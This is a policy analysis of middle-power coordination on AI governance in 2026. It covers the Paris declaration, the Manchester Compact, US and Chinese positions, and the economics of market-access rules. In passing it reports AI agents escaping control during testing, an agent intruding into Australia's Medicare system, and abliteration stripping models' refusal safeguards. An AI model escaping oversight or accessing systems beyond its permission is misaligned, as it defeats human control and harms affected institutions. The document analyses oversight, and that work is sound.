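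Another passage, which could turn out to be tougher, commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, throughout a model's life and under those authorities' oversight. Developers currently have little to comply with in most of the countries that signed, because few of them have binding standards for frontier models. The commitment will cover more as governments write rules. If Britain's new regulations on AI incidents cover developers, companies that signed in Paris will find it awkward to argue that Britain has no right to regulate them.

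In the best new commitment, developers promise mechanisms that can stop the models under their control, "including during training and internal use". That covers the stage at which the summer's escapes happened, which the September statement may have left out. But the companies decide when to use these mechanisms, and nobody outside has a right to check that they work.

The words "within their control" also exclude open-weight models that other people have downloaded. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, for example by abliteration, which means editing a model's parameters so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish open-weight models and Hugging Face hosts them, so these companies could hardly have signed a promise to recall downloaded copies.

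The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The repository could include test methods, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. It would help countries that can't test models themselves. This pledge is also the easiest to monitor, because anyone can see whether the repository exists and what is in it. AISI already publishes research, so Britain could contribute at once. The text doesn't specify who will run the repository or when it will open.

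The signatories say they are "committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and they call rapid alerts essential. But they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about them. The scope is good, covering serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which would include many near misses. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two.

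Governments also commit to giving whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns without retaliation. Britain made this commitment, but nine days after the meeting a House of Commons committee listed whistleblower protection among the gaps in British law and practice. The governments recognise that laws should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare system, would clearly have a use for such rules but isn't on the list.

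Verification gets almost no attention. The Élysée and Dutch government versions list it among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits the word. None of the specific commitments concerns verification.

The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc, who also points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. That criticism is fair, because no authority enforces the text and a signatory that breaks it faces mainly embarrassment. The declaration may still have some indirect legal force for companies. American regulators have long treated a broken public promise, such as one in a privacy policy, as a possible deception of consumers, and the state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August were already citing consumer-protection law. A company that advertised its Paris pledge on shutdown but had no working shutdown mechanism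 might face a similar claim.

The declaration was less than four weeks old in early December, which is too soon to judge it by results.

### What a new institution could build on

The September signatories wanted any new institution to build on existing international mechanisms, and several bodies already do parts of the work they had in mind.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can supply evidence. The General Assembly created it through resolution 79/325 in August 2025, and its 40 experts serve as individuals, not government representatives. They assess existing research and publish reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The panel's short report in September gave governments, including those with no testers of their own, an account of how the Hugging Face breach happened. But the panel can't test a model or make a company hand over its records, and its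 mandate excludes military AI.

Climate policy provides an encouraging precedent. Governments set up a scientific panel on climate change in 1988, and its first report, in 1990, helped prepare the UN climate convention of 1992. However, four years may be too slow for AI, and the convention set no binding limits on emissions.

Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated the high-level meeting in September 2025 that began the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and all 193 UN members had a chance to take part, according to UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*. Countries not invited to Paris or the G7 can speak at the Dialogue. However, it cannot adopt rules, and it meets once a year. If a model crossed a dangerous threshold a month after one session, the next would come far too late, so an institution would need a way to call an emergency meeting.

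BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* notes that neither the resolution that created these bodies nor the discussions around them are binding. BISI also expected disputes between supporters and sceptics of central governance to grow once the new bodies needed money. Still, the panel's creation shows that middle powers can set up a UN body without full American support. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. The Assembly could create another body by majority vote, but it couldn't order an American company to give outsiders access.

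The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is better at definitions and data. It has 38 members, including the United States but not China. Its 2019 AI principles were the first that governments agreed on together, and EU law uses a definition of AI close to the OECD's. The OECD also collects voluntary reports from developers on how they follow the G7's 2023 Hiroshima process code of conduct. It could probably write a common incident form faster than the UN. But it can't punish a company for sending a poor report, and the September signatories Kenya, Singapore and South Africa are not members.

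The strongest candidate for joint action on technical standards is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, including one in 2025 of AI agents working in several languages. The Paris signatories describe the network as a way to make test results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions.

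The network has no right of access to models, because each institute relies on agreements with developers or on its own country's law. Britain chairs the network, but the US government still asked in September that new models be kept from AISI.

Together, these bodies could assess evidence, host discussions, collect reports and draft tests. None can verify that a company or country is keeping a promise, and verification was the September signatories' most ambitious aim. Guterres has called for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. In Paris, seven weeks after the September statement, the signatories offered no draft mandate for an oversight body and set no date to negotiate one. They credited the September statement, among other efforts, with laying the groundwork for cooperation.

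### Smaller agreements

On 14 April 2026, five months before the September statement, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney and Finnish President Alexander Stubb met in Ottawa and agreed to work together on AI and other technology. AI Governance Tracker's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* describes plans to expand computing capacity and help industry and government adopt AI. The two countries agreed only to explore working together on frontier models and to consider whether Finland should take part in the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February to reduce their reliance on outside technology suppliers.

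The clearest commercial result is a memorandum of understanding between Export Development Canada, which is Canada's export-credit agency, and the Finnish company Nokia. It is meant to support the development of AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. Such memorandums usually don't oblige anyone to spend money, so the value of this one depends on whether the two sides follow it with financing and construction.

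Since September, small groups of countries have produced more plans than projects. Britain and Norway have a statement of intent on AI security and governance, and Singapore has proposed its trial of shared incident reports. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told the General Assembly that his country would set up a global AI hub for international organisations, development banks, companies and universities. He wants the hub to spread the benefits of AI, and it could help with the access to expertise that the September signatories asked for but didn't fund. In November, Japan, Britain and others were planning to make AI supply chains more secure, according to *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026). The United States joined that effort, which suggests that it will still work with middle powers on AI when the subject is supply rather than oversight.

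In their joint statement, Canada and Finland agreed to start negotiating a General Security of Information Agreement, a type of treaty that sets rules for protecting classified material one country receives from another. This is one of the statement's less noticed items, but it may matter most for incident reporting. The agreement isn't specific to AI, but governments are reluctant to send each other details of an unfixed flaw without such rules. If a coalition's members had these rules in place, they could exchange full reports, while others would get only a summary.

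## Should Britain lead the coordination?

Britain is the best single candidate to organise the technical side of middle-power coordination, because it has AISI and will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. It is a weaker candidate to lead the politics, since it depends heavily on American companies, has no law on frontier AI and did not sign the September statement. France, Canada, the Nordic initiators and the EU can each do something Britain can't, so sharing the work would probably be more effective than following one leader.

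### Chatham House's case

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) starts from the premise that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and concludes that Britain should help advance that cooperation.

The premise is easy to support. Twenty countries agreed on a text in about a week in September, four more signed in Paris, and several have since proposed smaller arrangements. But it follows that Britain should lead only if cooperation needs an organiser and Britain can do the job on terms it will accept. The September signatories set up no secretariat, agreed no budget and scheduled no further meeting, so they clearly need an organiser. It is much less certain that Britain can take on the role on acceptable terms. Britain could also help in a less demanding way, by lending AISI's experts to a group that Norway chaired.

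In July Chatham House had been more concerned with British dependence on the United States. Its *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) came out a week before Andy Burnham took office. It noted that the Tech Prosperity Deal, which Britain signed during Donald Trump's state visit and which promised £150 billion of investment, was reportedly on hold. Washington had also just restricted access to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. The paper advised Britain to build national strengths, do distinctive things well at home, and pool what it could with other countries.

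Most of the proposed pooling involved technology that governments buy or build. NATO members could agree on common standards for cloud services, which would let them buy together and switch suppliers. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund could back open-source projects in Europe and the Commonwealth. Britain could also put part of any spare computing capacity towards a "technology stack", hardware and software that middle powers would share. AISI appeared only briefly, among the steps Britain should take at home, though the institute said AISI gave the country "international standing that capital cannot buy".

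By December the discussion had turned to the danger of losing control of AI. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against that danger, but needs the United States and China on board.

This adds a second step to the October position. Middle powers can share incident reports or buy cloud services together without American consent. But guardrails on AI that builds better AI have to bind the companies doing that research. Nearly all of them are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments have to agree.

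The two steps could still conflict, because a coalition formed to rely less on Washington would find it awkward to invite Washington in. Britain could reduce the problem by starting with modest technical agreements among middle powers, such as a common form for incident reports, and then taking them to the G20. Bringing Washington in would be harder if Britain spent 2027 promoting a rival technology stack.

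The December plan is also more hopeful than Chatham House's March paper, *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), which argued that the political economy of AI makes international coordination "close to impossible" because the United States and China put national advantage first. It advised governments and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and work out how to push for coordination afterwards. The summer's escapes by AI agents were alarming, but none did the kind of damage that usually changes a great power's position. Chatham House has no house line, so the difference may simply reflect who was writing.

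### From Kendall's partners to the Manchester Compact

British ministers have broadened their plans in a similar way. In April, under the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, Liz Kendall proposed working with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. According to RUSI, which hosted her speech, she thought closer work with middle powers would make Britain safer and more resilient, while the country kept a "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. A group of four is small enough to share sensitive findings, but it could hardly claim to write global rules.

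Burnham wants a much larger agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham based his claim to be an "honest broker" on Britain's relationships with the EU, the United States and China, and on AISI's expertise. Burnham also said that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions on AI, according to Koopman (2026) in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*. In October Kanishka Narayan linked AISI's list of areas for technical standards to Britain's G20 presidency.

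On 30 November Burnham told Parliament's Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister, that he wanted G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in November 2027. AISI had written to him the day before, stressing its uncertainty but saying it believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

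The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told the committee that the independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. That would go well beyond what AISI does now. American bank regulators set a precedent by keeping resident examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners have legal powers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, pointed out at the hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about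 how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Experts inside a lab would do little for the public if the company could edit their reports.

Burnham's guardrails overlap heavily with the September statement, which also includes human control, independent evaluation and incident reporting. They leave out the statement's mandatory testing before release, capability thresholds and possible international institution. Britain could now easily accept the statement's principles, but it would probably find the words "mandatory" and "institution" harder to explain to Trump.

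Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has a more ambitious goal, a worldwide convention on AI, and has called for evidence on how Britain could use its year in the G20 chair to secure one. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth*, has a chapter on Britain's international leadership with "a window of opportunity" in its title. A convention normally binds the states that ratify it, while a G20 compact would probably be a political promise. Governments negotiated the landmine treaty in about a year, but without the great powers that Burnham wants to include.

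### The wrong twenty?

The G20's members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It includes the United States and China, as well as Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, none of which joined the September statement. That makes it a better forum than the September group for a deal that covers the countries building frontier models.

It is a poor match for the existing coalition. Only five of the twenty countries that signed in September are members in their own right. Another seven are represented only through the EU and one, Kenya, through the African Union. The remaining seven have no seat: Norway, Iceland, Moldova, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. These seven include one of the statement's two sponsors and the country that proposed the pilot on incident reports.

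A G20 host can invite guests, as Brazil did in 2024 with Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It can also leave out members. Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, a full member that later signed the September 2026 statement, to the summit in Miami.

The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text. The United States, which has resisted attempts to restrain AI, sets the agenda until Britain takes over. The cover of Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a guide to the meeting on 14 and 15 December, lists three themes: economic growth, affordable energy, and innovation, which includes "supporting super intelligence". AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before that meeting. Burnham has also chosen his words with Trump in mind, telling MPs that "guardrails" was the president's own phrase.

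Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, Brown hosted the London summit, where leaders agreed to set up the Financial Stability Board. The board coordinates standards for banks and markets. Its members put these standards into their own laws and review one another's progress, but the board has no power to punish anyone. A similar board for AI could turn AISI's technical proposals into rules without a new treaty.

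The comparison makes Burnham's chances look better than they are, though. In 2009 banks had already failed on both sides of the Atlantic, and the American government wanted a deal as badly as Brown did. Britain also had one of the world's two biggest financial centres and regulated many of the banks concerned. It has no such authority over the leading AI companies.

Time is another problem. Burnham acknowledged that the world can't wait until November 2027 to act. Enikos reports turbulence inside the British government and says Burnham at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. His interest may be genuine, but it is recent, and other governments will want to know whether it will last through a full year of negotiation.

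### What Britain brings

AISI is the main reason to choose Britain. It has worked with every leading American developer, and Britain coordinates the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence on advanced AI. Cavanaugh and Singer note that more than 100 experts write the report, with advice from a panel that over thirty governments nominated. Those governments have already sent people to a British-run project, so they don't have to be persuaded that Britain can manage one.

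Burnham has now offered AISI's expertise to other countries. This could begin to meet one of the September statement's most expensive requests, that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. But AISI has only about 100 specialists, who also have to keep up with new models. Assigning two to each of the twenty September countries would take up about 40% of them. Training other countries' testers and publishing its methods would provide much more help for the same staff time. The latest Budget put £500 million towards purposes that include testing frontier models, cyber defence and protecting schools and hospitals, so AISI's share may be modest.

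AISI's confidentiality rules matter as much as its size. Developers let AISI examine unreleased models by agreement, and they might not let it share the results with the Kenyan or Norwegian government. Britain would have to negotiate that permission before its offer could be of much use for the newest models.

Britain's record as a host is good but uneven. At Bletchley in 2023 it insisted on inviting China despite reported objections from other countries and unease among its own parliamentarians. The British Foreign Policy Group's *AI safety summit a new era for global tech governance* (2023) describes bringing all the relevant parties together as the summit's singular success. Britain got the United States and China to sign the same declaration on AI, which few other hosts have done.

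The consensus weakened soon afterwards. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes deep fractures revealed at the February 2025 summit in Paris, but also room for states to act as bridges between the major powers. Britain contributed to those fractures by joining the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, which about sixty countries, including China, supported. British officials said the text was too vague on global governance and national security. They had a point, but a country that wants to mediate between the major powers will have to sign some imperfect texts.

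British institutions can still bring companies together. On 4 December, leading developers announced their support for the ten Dumfries House Principles, after King Charles had invited them to a meeting in Scotland two months earlier. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. Google had stayed out of the Paris Call less than four weeks before. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on British-American relations, drafted the principles, and companies may find it easier to accept a charity's text than a government's. Like the Paris Call, the principles are voluntary.

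Britain also has a commercial interest, so it is not a fully neutral broker. Cavanaugh and Singer count more than 12,500 people in Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for customers and regulators. The Commons committee wants Britain to become a leading exporter of these services. If AISI drafts the international standards, British firms will have a head start in selling the tests. Many standard-setters have similar interests, and opening the drafting to other countries' institutes would be a reasonable remedy.

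### What stands in its way

Britain has more to lose than most middle powers from an argument with Washington. Its police, banks and ministries rely on American technology, as those of many other countries do. But the American government could also withdraw Britain's privileged access to unreleased models and the information that British officials, unlike those of other middle powers, get through unusually close intelligence ties.

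Britain's privileges gave it little influence in June. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been able to test both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but with both models offline the government could say only that it was in touch with Washington and "monitoring the situation closely". The privileges didn't prevent Washington's September request about AISI's testing either. A country in this position will be tempted to soften any coalition's demands before Washington objects.

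Britain's intelligence ties could also distance it from the countries it would lead. Under the limits ministers proposed in October, Britain could share reports collected under its cyber law with the United States but not with Singapore, Kenya or Japan. Members would have reason to ask whether their coordinator was more loyal to the United States than to them. Ministers could fix this fairly easily by letting Britain share summaries of AI incidents with any government that agreed to protect them.

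Britain's lack of a law on frontier AI is a more serious weakness. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a GovAI study of British policy, describes how Britain, unlike the EU, refrained from regulating the development of frontier models. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it but has not done so. Britain would therefore be asking other countries to accept duties on incident reporting and outside checks that it has not yet imposed at home.

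Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham thinks common international principles should precede a dedicated AI bill, and that the government has no timetable for one. There is a sensible case for this order, because developers work in many countries and a law that Parliament passed in early 2027 might conflict with a compact that leaders agreed in November.

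The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* makes the opposite case, based on a meeting of experts. They advised Britain to act at once to secure a leading position, and to give the bill international scope because AI companies are based around the world and their models cross borders easily. A law would also give British negotiators a working example, rather than a proposal, to show other governments.

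The experts have the better argument. If Britain waits for the summit, a bill would be unlikely to reach Parliament before 2028, and the summit may produce very little. Ministers could start with duties that almost any agreement would include, such as reporting escapes by AI agents, and leave contested questions like release thresholds until later. The new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may let them do part of this through regulations.

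Being outside the EU makes it harder for Britain to lead. Eight of the twenty September countries apply the AI Act as EU members, and Norway and Iceland normally adopt the EU's single-market laws through the European Economic Area. Half the coalition therefore has, or expects to have, AI rules that Britain has no vote on. If AISI's standards required different tests, developers would have to test twice or choose the larger market.

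Britain could work towards mutual recognition of AI test results with the EU. AISI and the European Commission's AI Office would agree on what makes a good test of, say, a model's hacking skills, and each would accept the other's results as evidence. Neither would have to adopt the other's law. Companies would save time, and countries with no testers could use the same results.

Britain has also failed to sustain its science diplomacy. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reports MPs' complaint that the government takes an "opportunistic approach" to international science and technology agreements and risks "substituting activity for strategy". By early December Britain had a statement with Norway, a defence partnership with the United States, a signature in Paris, an offer of help from AISI and a planned compact. These could fit together, but ministers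 haven't explained how.

### The other candidates

| Candidate | Main strength | Main weakness | September statement | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI and the 2027 G20 presidency | No frontier AI law, and much to lose from a dispute with Washington | No | Yes |
| France | Brought governments and companies together in Paris | About to lose the G7 presidency, and wants its own frontier AI | No | Yes |
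| Canada | Carney's leadership and research talent | Economy depends on the United States | Yes | Yes |
| Norway and Finland | Started the September coalition | Little capacity to test frontier models | Yes | Yes |
| EU | Binding rules and a large market | Divided members, and regulates the companies it would have to persuade | Commission only | No |

France has done the most since September to turn general language into promises from companies. It has Mistral and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and it is less afraid than Britain of annoying Washington. But this independence has caused friction within Europe. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes how France at first opposed EU participation in Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains that now has 24 signatories. The EU joined in late June 2026. Brookings sees the dispute as a sign of European fragmentation,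 and concludes that middle powers default to American-led frameworks when they haven't built their own.

France also loses its best platform at the end of the year, when the G7 presidency passes to the United States. This strengthens Britain's claim considerably, because Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and will be the only middle power chairing either group.

Canada has the clearest political message. Carney gave the middle-power idea its slogan in January, and Canada signed in both September and November. It has good links with Europe, and RUSI notes that it was the first non-EU country to join SAFE, a programme that lets Canadian firms bid for EU-funded defence contracts. But Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, so Washington could retaliate through trade far more easily against Canada than against Norway.

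Norway and Finland have shown that they can gather signatures quickly. Norway also led the campaign for the 2008 treaty banning cluster bombs, so its diplomats know how to run a negotiation that great powers dislike. Neither country has a national AI champion to protect, which makes them more credible as neutral chairs than Britain or France. But neither has a large testing institute, so they would need AISI or another outside body to check a developer's claim that its new model was safe.

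The EU is the only candidate that already has binding power over AI developers. Any agreement would need that power, but it also makes the EU rather unsuited to being the chair. The Commission may soon open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it can't easily regulate them while mediating with the American government. Countries outside the EU would also be joining a system whose laws they can't vote on.

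### Sharing the work

Several proposals would pair Britain with Canada. University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* argues that the two should lead a middle-power coalition, and the RUSI paper recommends a partnership on putting AI to use. The two countries trust each other and, as members of the Five Eyes, can share classified information. But RUSI points out that both lack scale, and their close ties to America would leave them with many of the same vulnerabilities. Adding Norway or Finland would bring in the September coalition, and adding the Commission would bring in binding law.

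The landmine negotiations of 1997 are a good model for dividing the work. Canada set a shared deadline through Lloyd Axworthy's invitation and hosted the signing, Austria drafted the treaty, and Norway hosted the final negotiations.

Britain could draft the AI tests and the incident form, because AISI has the experts. Norway and Finland could keep the wider coalition together and speak for the countries without a G20 seat. The Commission could check early drafts against the AI Act, and Singapore could try out the incident form in its pilot. Canada and Germany already lead an alliance on shared technology, so that work would stay separate from the talks with Washington. Britain would give up some control over its compact, but many more governments would support the text when it reached the G20.

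Shared leadership often fails because nobody feels responsible for the next meeting. Britain can solve that more easily than anyone else, since the presidency gives it a year of ministerial meetings and many officials to run them. It should also sign the September statement, or explain publicly which part it rejects, before asking the signatories to follow its lead.

Burnham will also have to decide what to do if the United States refuses to sign a meaningful compact. The G20 works by consensus, so he could weaken the text until Trump accepted it. Or he could take the stronger version to a "coalition of the willing", the phrase in the Enikos headline, and invite Norway's group to join. The second option would test whether Britain is prepared to lead middle powers when the United States objects. Other governments would find it easier to commit officials to the project if Burnham told them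 early in 2027 which option he would choose.

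## Can rules made without the United States and China work?

Rules that middle powers make on their own can probably change how frontier developers test and sell their models. These rules can have much less effect on what a company builds inside an American or Chinese data centre, and very little on a model whose parameters are already public.

### The case against trying

The countries that signed the September statement host almost none of the frontier developers. Their inspectors can't enter a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia without permission. The AI agents that escaped over the summer did so during testing and development, the stage that foreign governments see least.

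A government that acts anyway may lose investment, access to models, or both. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no middle power wants to fall out of favour with Washington, because it could lose free access to American compute and models. The June order showed that this fear is reasonable. Leicht adds that joining a process led by China would draw American suspicion, so middle powers can't avoid the problem by turning to China instead.

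*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al.), makes the fullest case for pessimism. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it gains little from an international agreement that constrains them. China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model parameters and training methods. Middle powers worry about access to the technology, which has made them less keen on strict rules. France and Germany, for example, successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the most general models.

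According to Chatham House, industry estimates put the hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, while the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act. The gap is less serious than it sounds, because regulators don't need to build the models they inspect. The shortage of people who can test a frontier model is a bigger problem than the shortage of money.

Parts of the argument are now out of date. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models five months after the paper appeared, and has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. But the incentives of the US and Chinese governments have changed little.

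### What Washington will accept

The American government rejects international control of AI but accepts some of the safety practices that the September signatories want. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September he told the Security Council that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

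Washington has offered other countries a commercial partnership instead. In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity to members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he urged them to pursue "innovation sovereignty", which means contributing to future breakthroughs rather than building every layer of the technology at home. The offer is decent for the Netherlands, which has ASML, but it gives Kenya no say over whether a model is safe.

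On 29 September, eight days after the middle powers published their statement, Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

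- Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. They also make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

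The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves, though the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Basu is right about enforcement. But the accord's provisions for companies go further than the September statement's in one respect, because they plainly cover training. The middle powers mentioned only testing before "deployment" and never defined the word.

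Helberg opposes working with international bodies on AI frameworks but sees "potential benefits" in coordinating responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). That leaves allies a small opening, and incident reports probably fit it better than anything else the signatories want.

### What Beijing will accept

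China's official language is much closer to the September statement. On 15 September, six days before the launch, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from getting out of control and said that China supports the UN as the main channel for governing it (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). China also has domestic rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content, Reuters reported.

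China has also proposed an institution. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Li stressed sharing the technology with developing countries more than inspecting the companies that build it, so the organisation might not do what the September signatories want.

China doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the statement. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported a week after the launch that China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. The two sponsors also have a diplomatic channel to China. In July its foreign minister, Wang Yi, visited Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway, and Xinhua's *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance* (2026) says the five countries agreed to explore common rules. That is the Chinese government's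 account, and the Nordic governments might describe the result more cautiously.

China risks little by using friendly language until someone asks to inspect a Chinese developer. Its diplomats may also prefer to settle matters with Washington. After a summit in late September, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In October, Wang urged both countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua 2026, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*). Middle powers want the two countries to talk, but those talks could produce global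 rules that middle powers had no part in writing.

| The September signatories want | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | Voluntary company controls on what models do | Agrees, in similar words |
| Independent evaluation | Outside auditors, under a voluntary accord | Unlikely to give outsiders access to model parameters |
| Shared incident reports | Agreed to a channel with China | Agreed to a channel with the United States |
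| Common standards | Opposes global ones | Wants global ones |
| An international institution | Rejects it | Supports the UN, and has proposed a body of its own |

### Conditions on market access

Middle powers can make rules for anyone who sells to their citizens, wherever the seller is based. A company complies with such a rule if the yearly profit it would lose by leaving the countries that enforce it is larger than the yearly cost of complying, including tests, staff and delayed releases.

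Suppose a coalition requires independent testing before release. All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI company makes a yearly profit of $1.2 billion in the EU, $0.4 billion in Britain, $0.2 billion in Canada and $0.2 billion in the other member countries, or $2 billion altogether. Complying costs it $1.5 billion a year.

| Who enforces the rule | Profit at stake | Cost of complying | What the company does |
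|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion | Complies |
| Everyone except Britain | $1.6 billion | $1.5 billion | Complies, narrowly |
| Everyone except the EU | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion | Leaves the remaining countries |
| Everyone except the EU, with a cheaper rule | $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion | Complies |

The coalition survives without Britain but fails without the EU. A company has to test each model whether it sells to four countries or forty, so its costs barely fall when a member drops out. Without the EU, the remaining sales no longer justify those costs, and the company leaves. Britain and Canada then lose access to its models and will be under pressure to drop the rule as well.

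The company also has reason to encourage the EU to defect. While everyone enforces the rule, it keeps $0.5 billion of its profit in these countries after paying for compliance. If the EU drops out, the company can leave the others and keep the whole $1.2 billion it makes in the EU. The EU's defection is therefore worth $0.7 billion a year to the company, which could offer to spend nearly that much on European data centres or discounts in return. The US government could add pressure by threatening tariffs.

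A cheaper rule is much easier to enforce. If the coalition required only incident reports and good records of what AI agents do, at a hypothetical cost of $0.6 billion, its smaller members could enforce the rule without the EU. That is a good reason to begin with reporting and add expensive tests later.

Real companies would consider more than this year's profit. One that is still losing money would count the profit it hopes to make later, and any company would worry about losing customers to a rival, both of which favour staying. But a company might leave, even at a loss, to discourage other countries from copying the rule. None of these considerations matter if the American government forbids the company to comply.

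### One system for every market

A company that complies with a rule in one large market sometimes finds it cheaper to apply the same rule everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels Effect", after the EU's influence on products sold outside Europe. The effect depends on how hard it is to make different versions of a product for different markets. Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide when the EU required a common charging port, because making two versions of the hardware would have been inconvenient. But when the EU made Apple allow rival app stores in 2024, the company changed the software for European users and left most others with the old system.

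Chatham House finds that the Brussels Effect has yet to appear in AI, because many governments that might have copied the EU have turned away from hard regulation or towards deals with Washington and Beijing. But companies can still change their conduct when no other country copies the law. According to the same paper, most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

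A developer can add a label or a filter to a frontier model for European users only. But it usually trains a model once for all its markets, so containing AI agents more securely during training would benefit people outside Europe too. Rules on training would therefore spread furthest if companies accepted them, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

Testing before release is somewhere between the two. A developer could launch a model in the United States, test it for Europe a month later, and still comply with European law. Middle powers could prevent this by refusing to admit any model that had gone on sale anywhere before independent testing. The US government would almost certainly call that an attempt to regulate American sales, with some justification.

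### Common terms for testing

The White House Accord has created a use for common tests, because auditors who check a company's controls need to agree on what to look for. On 3 December the White House said the six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

AISI and its partners in the international testing network could publish methods that the auditors are free to use. A company audited in California and a company tested in London could then report results in the same terms, and the US government would not have to accept foreign authority. This is the most promising of the four routes for 2027 because it costs little and would still be useful if the United States never joined any international agreement.

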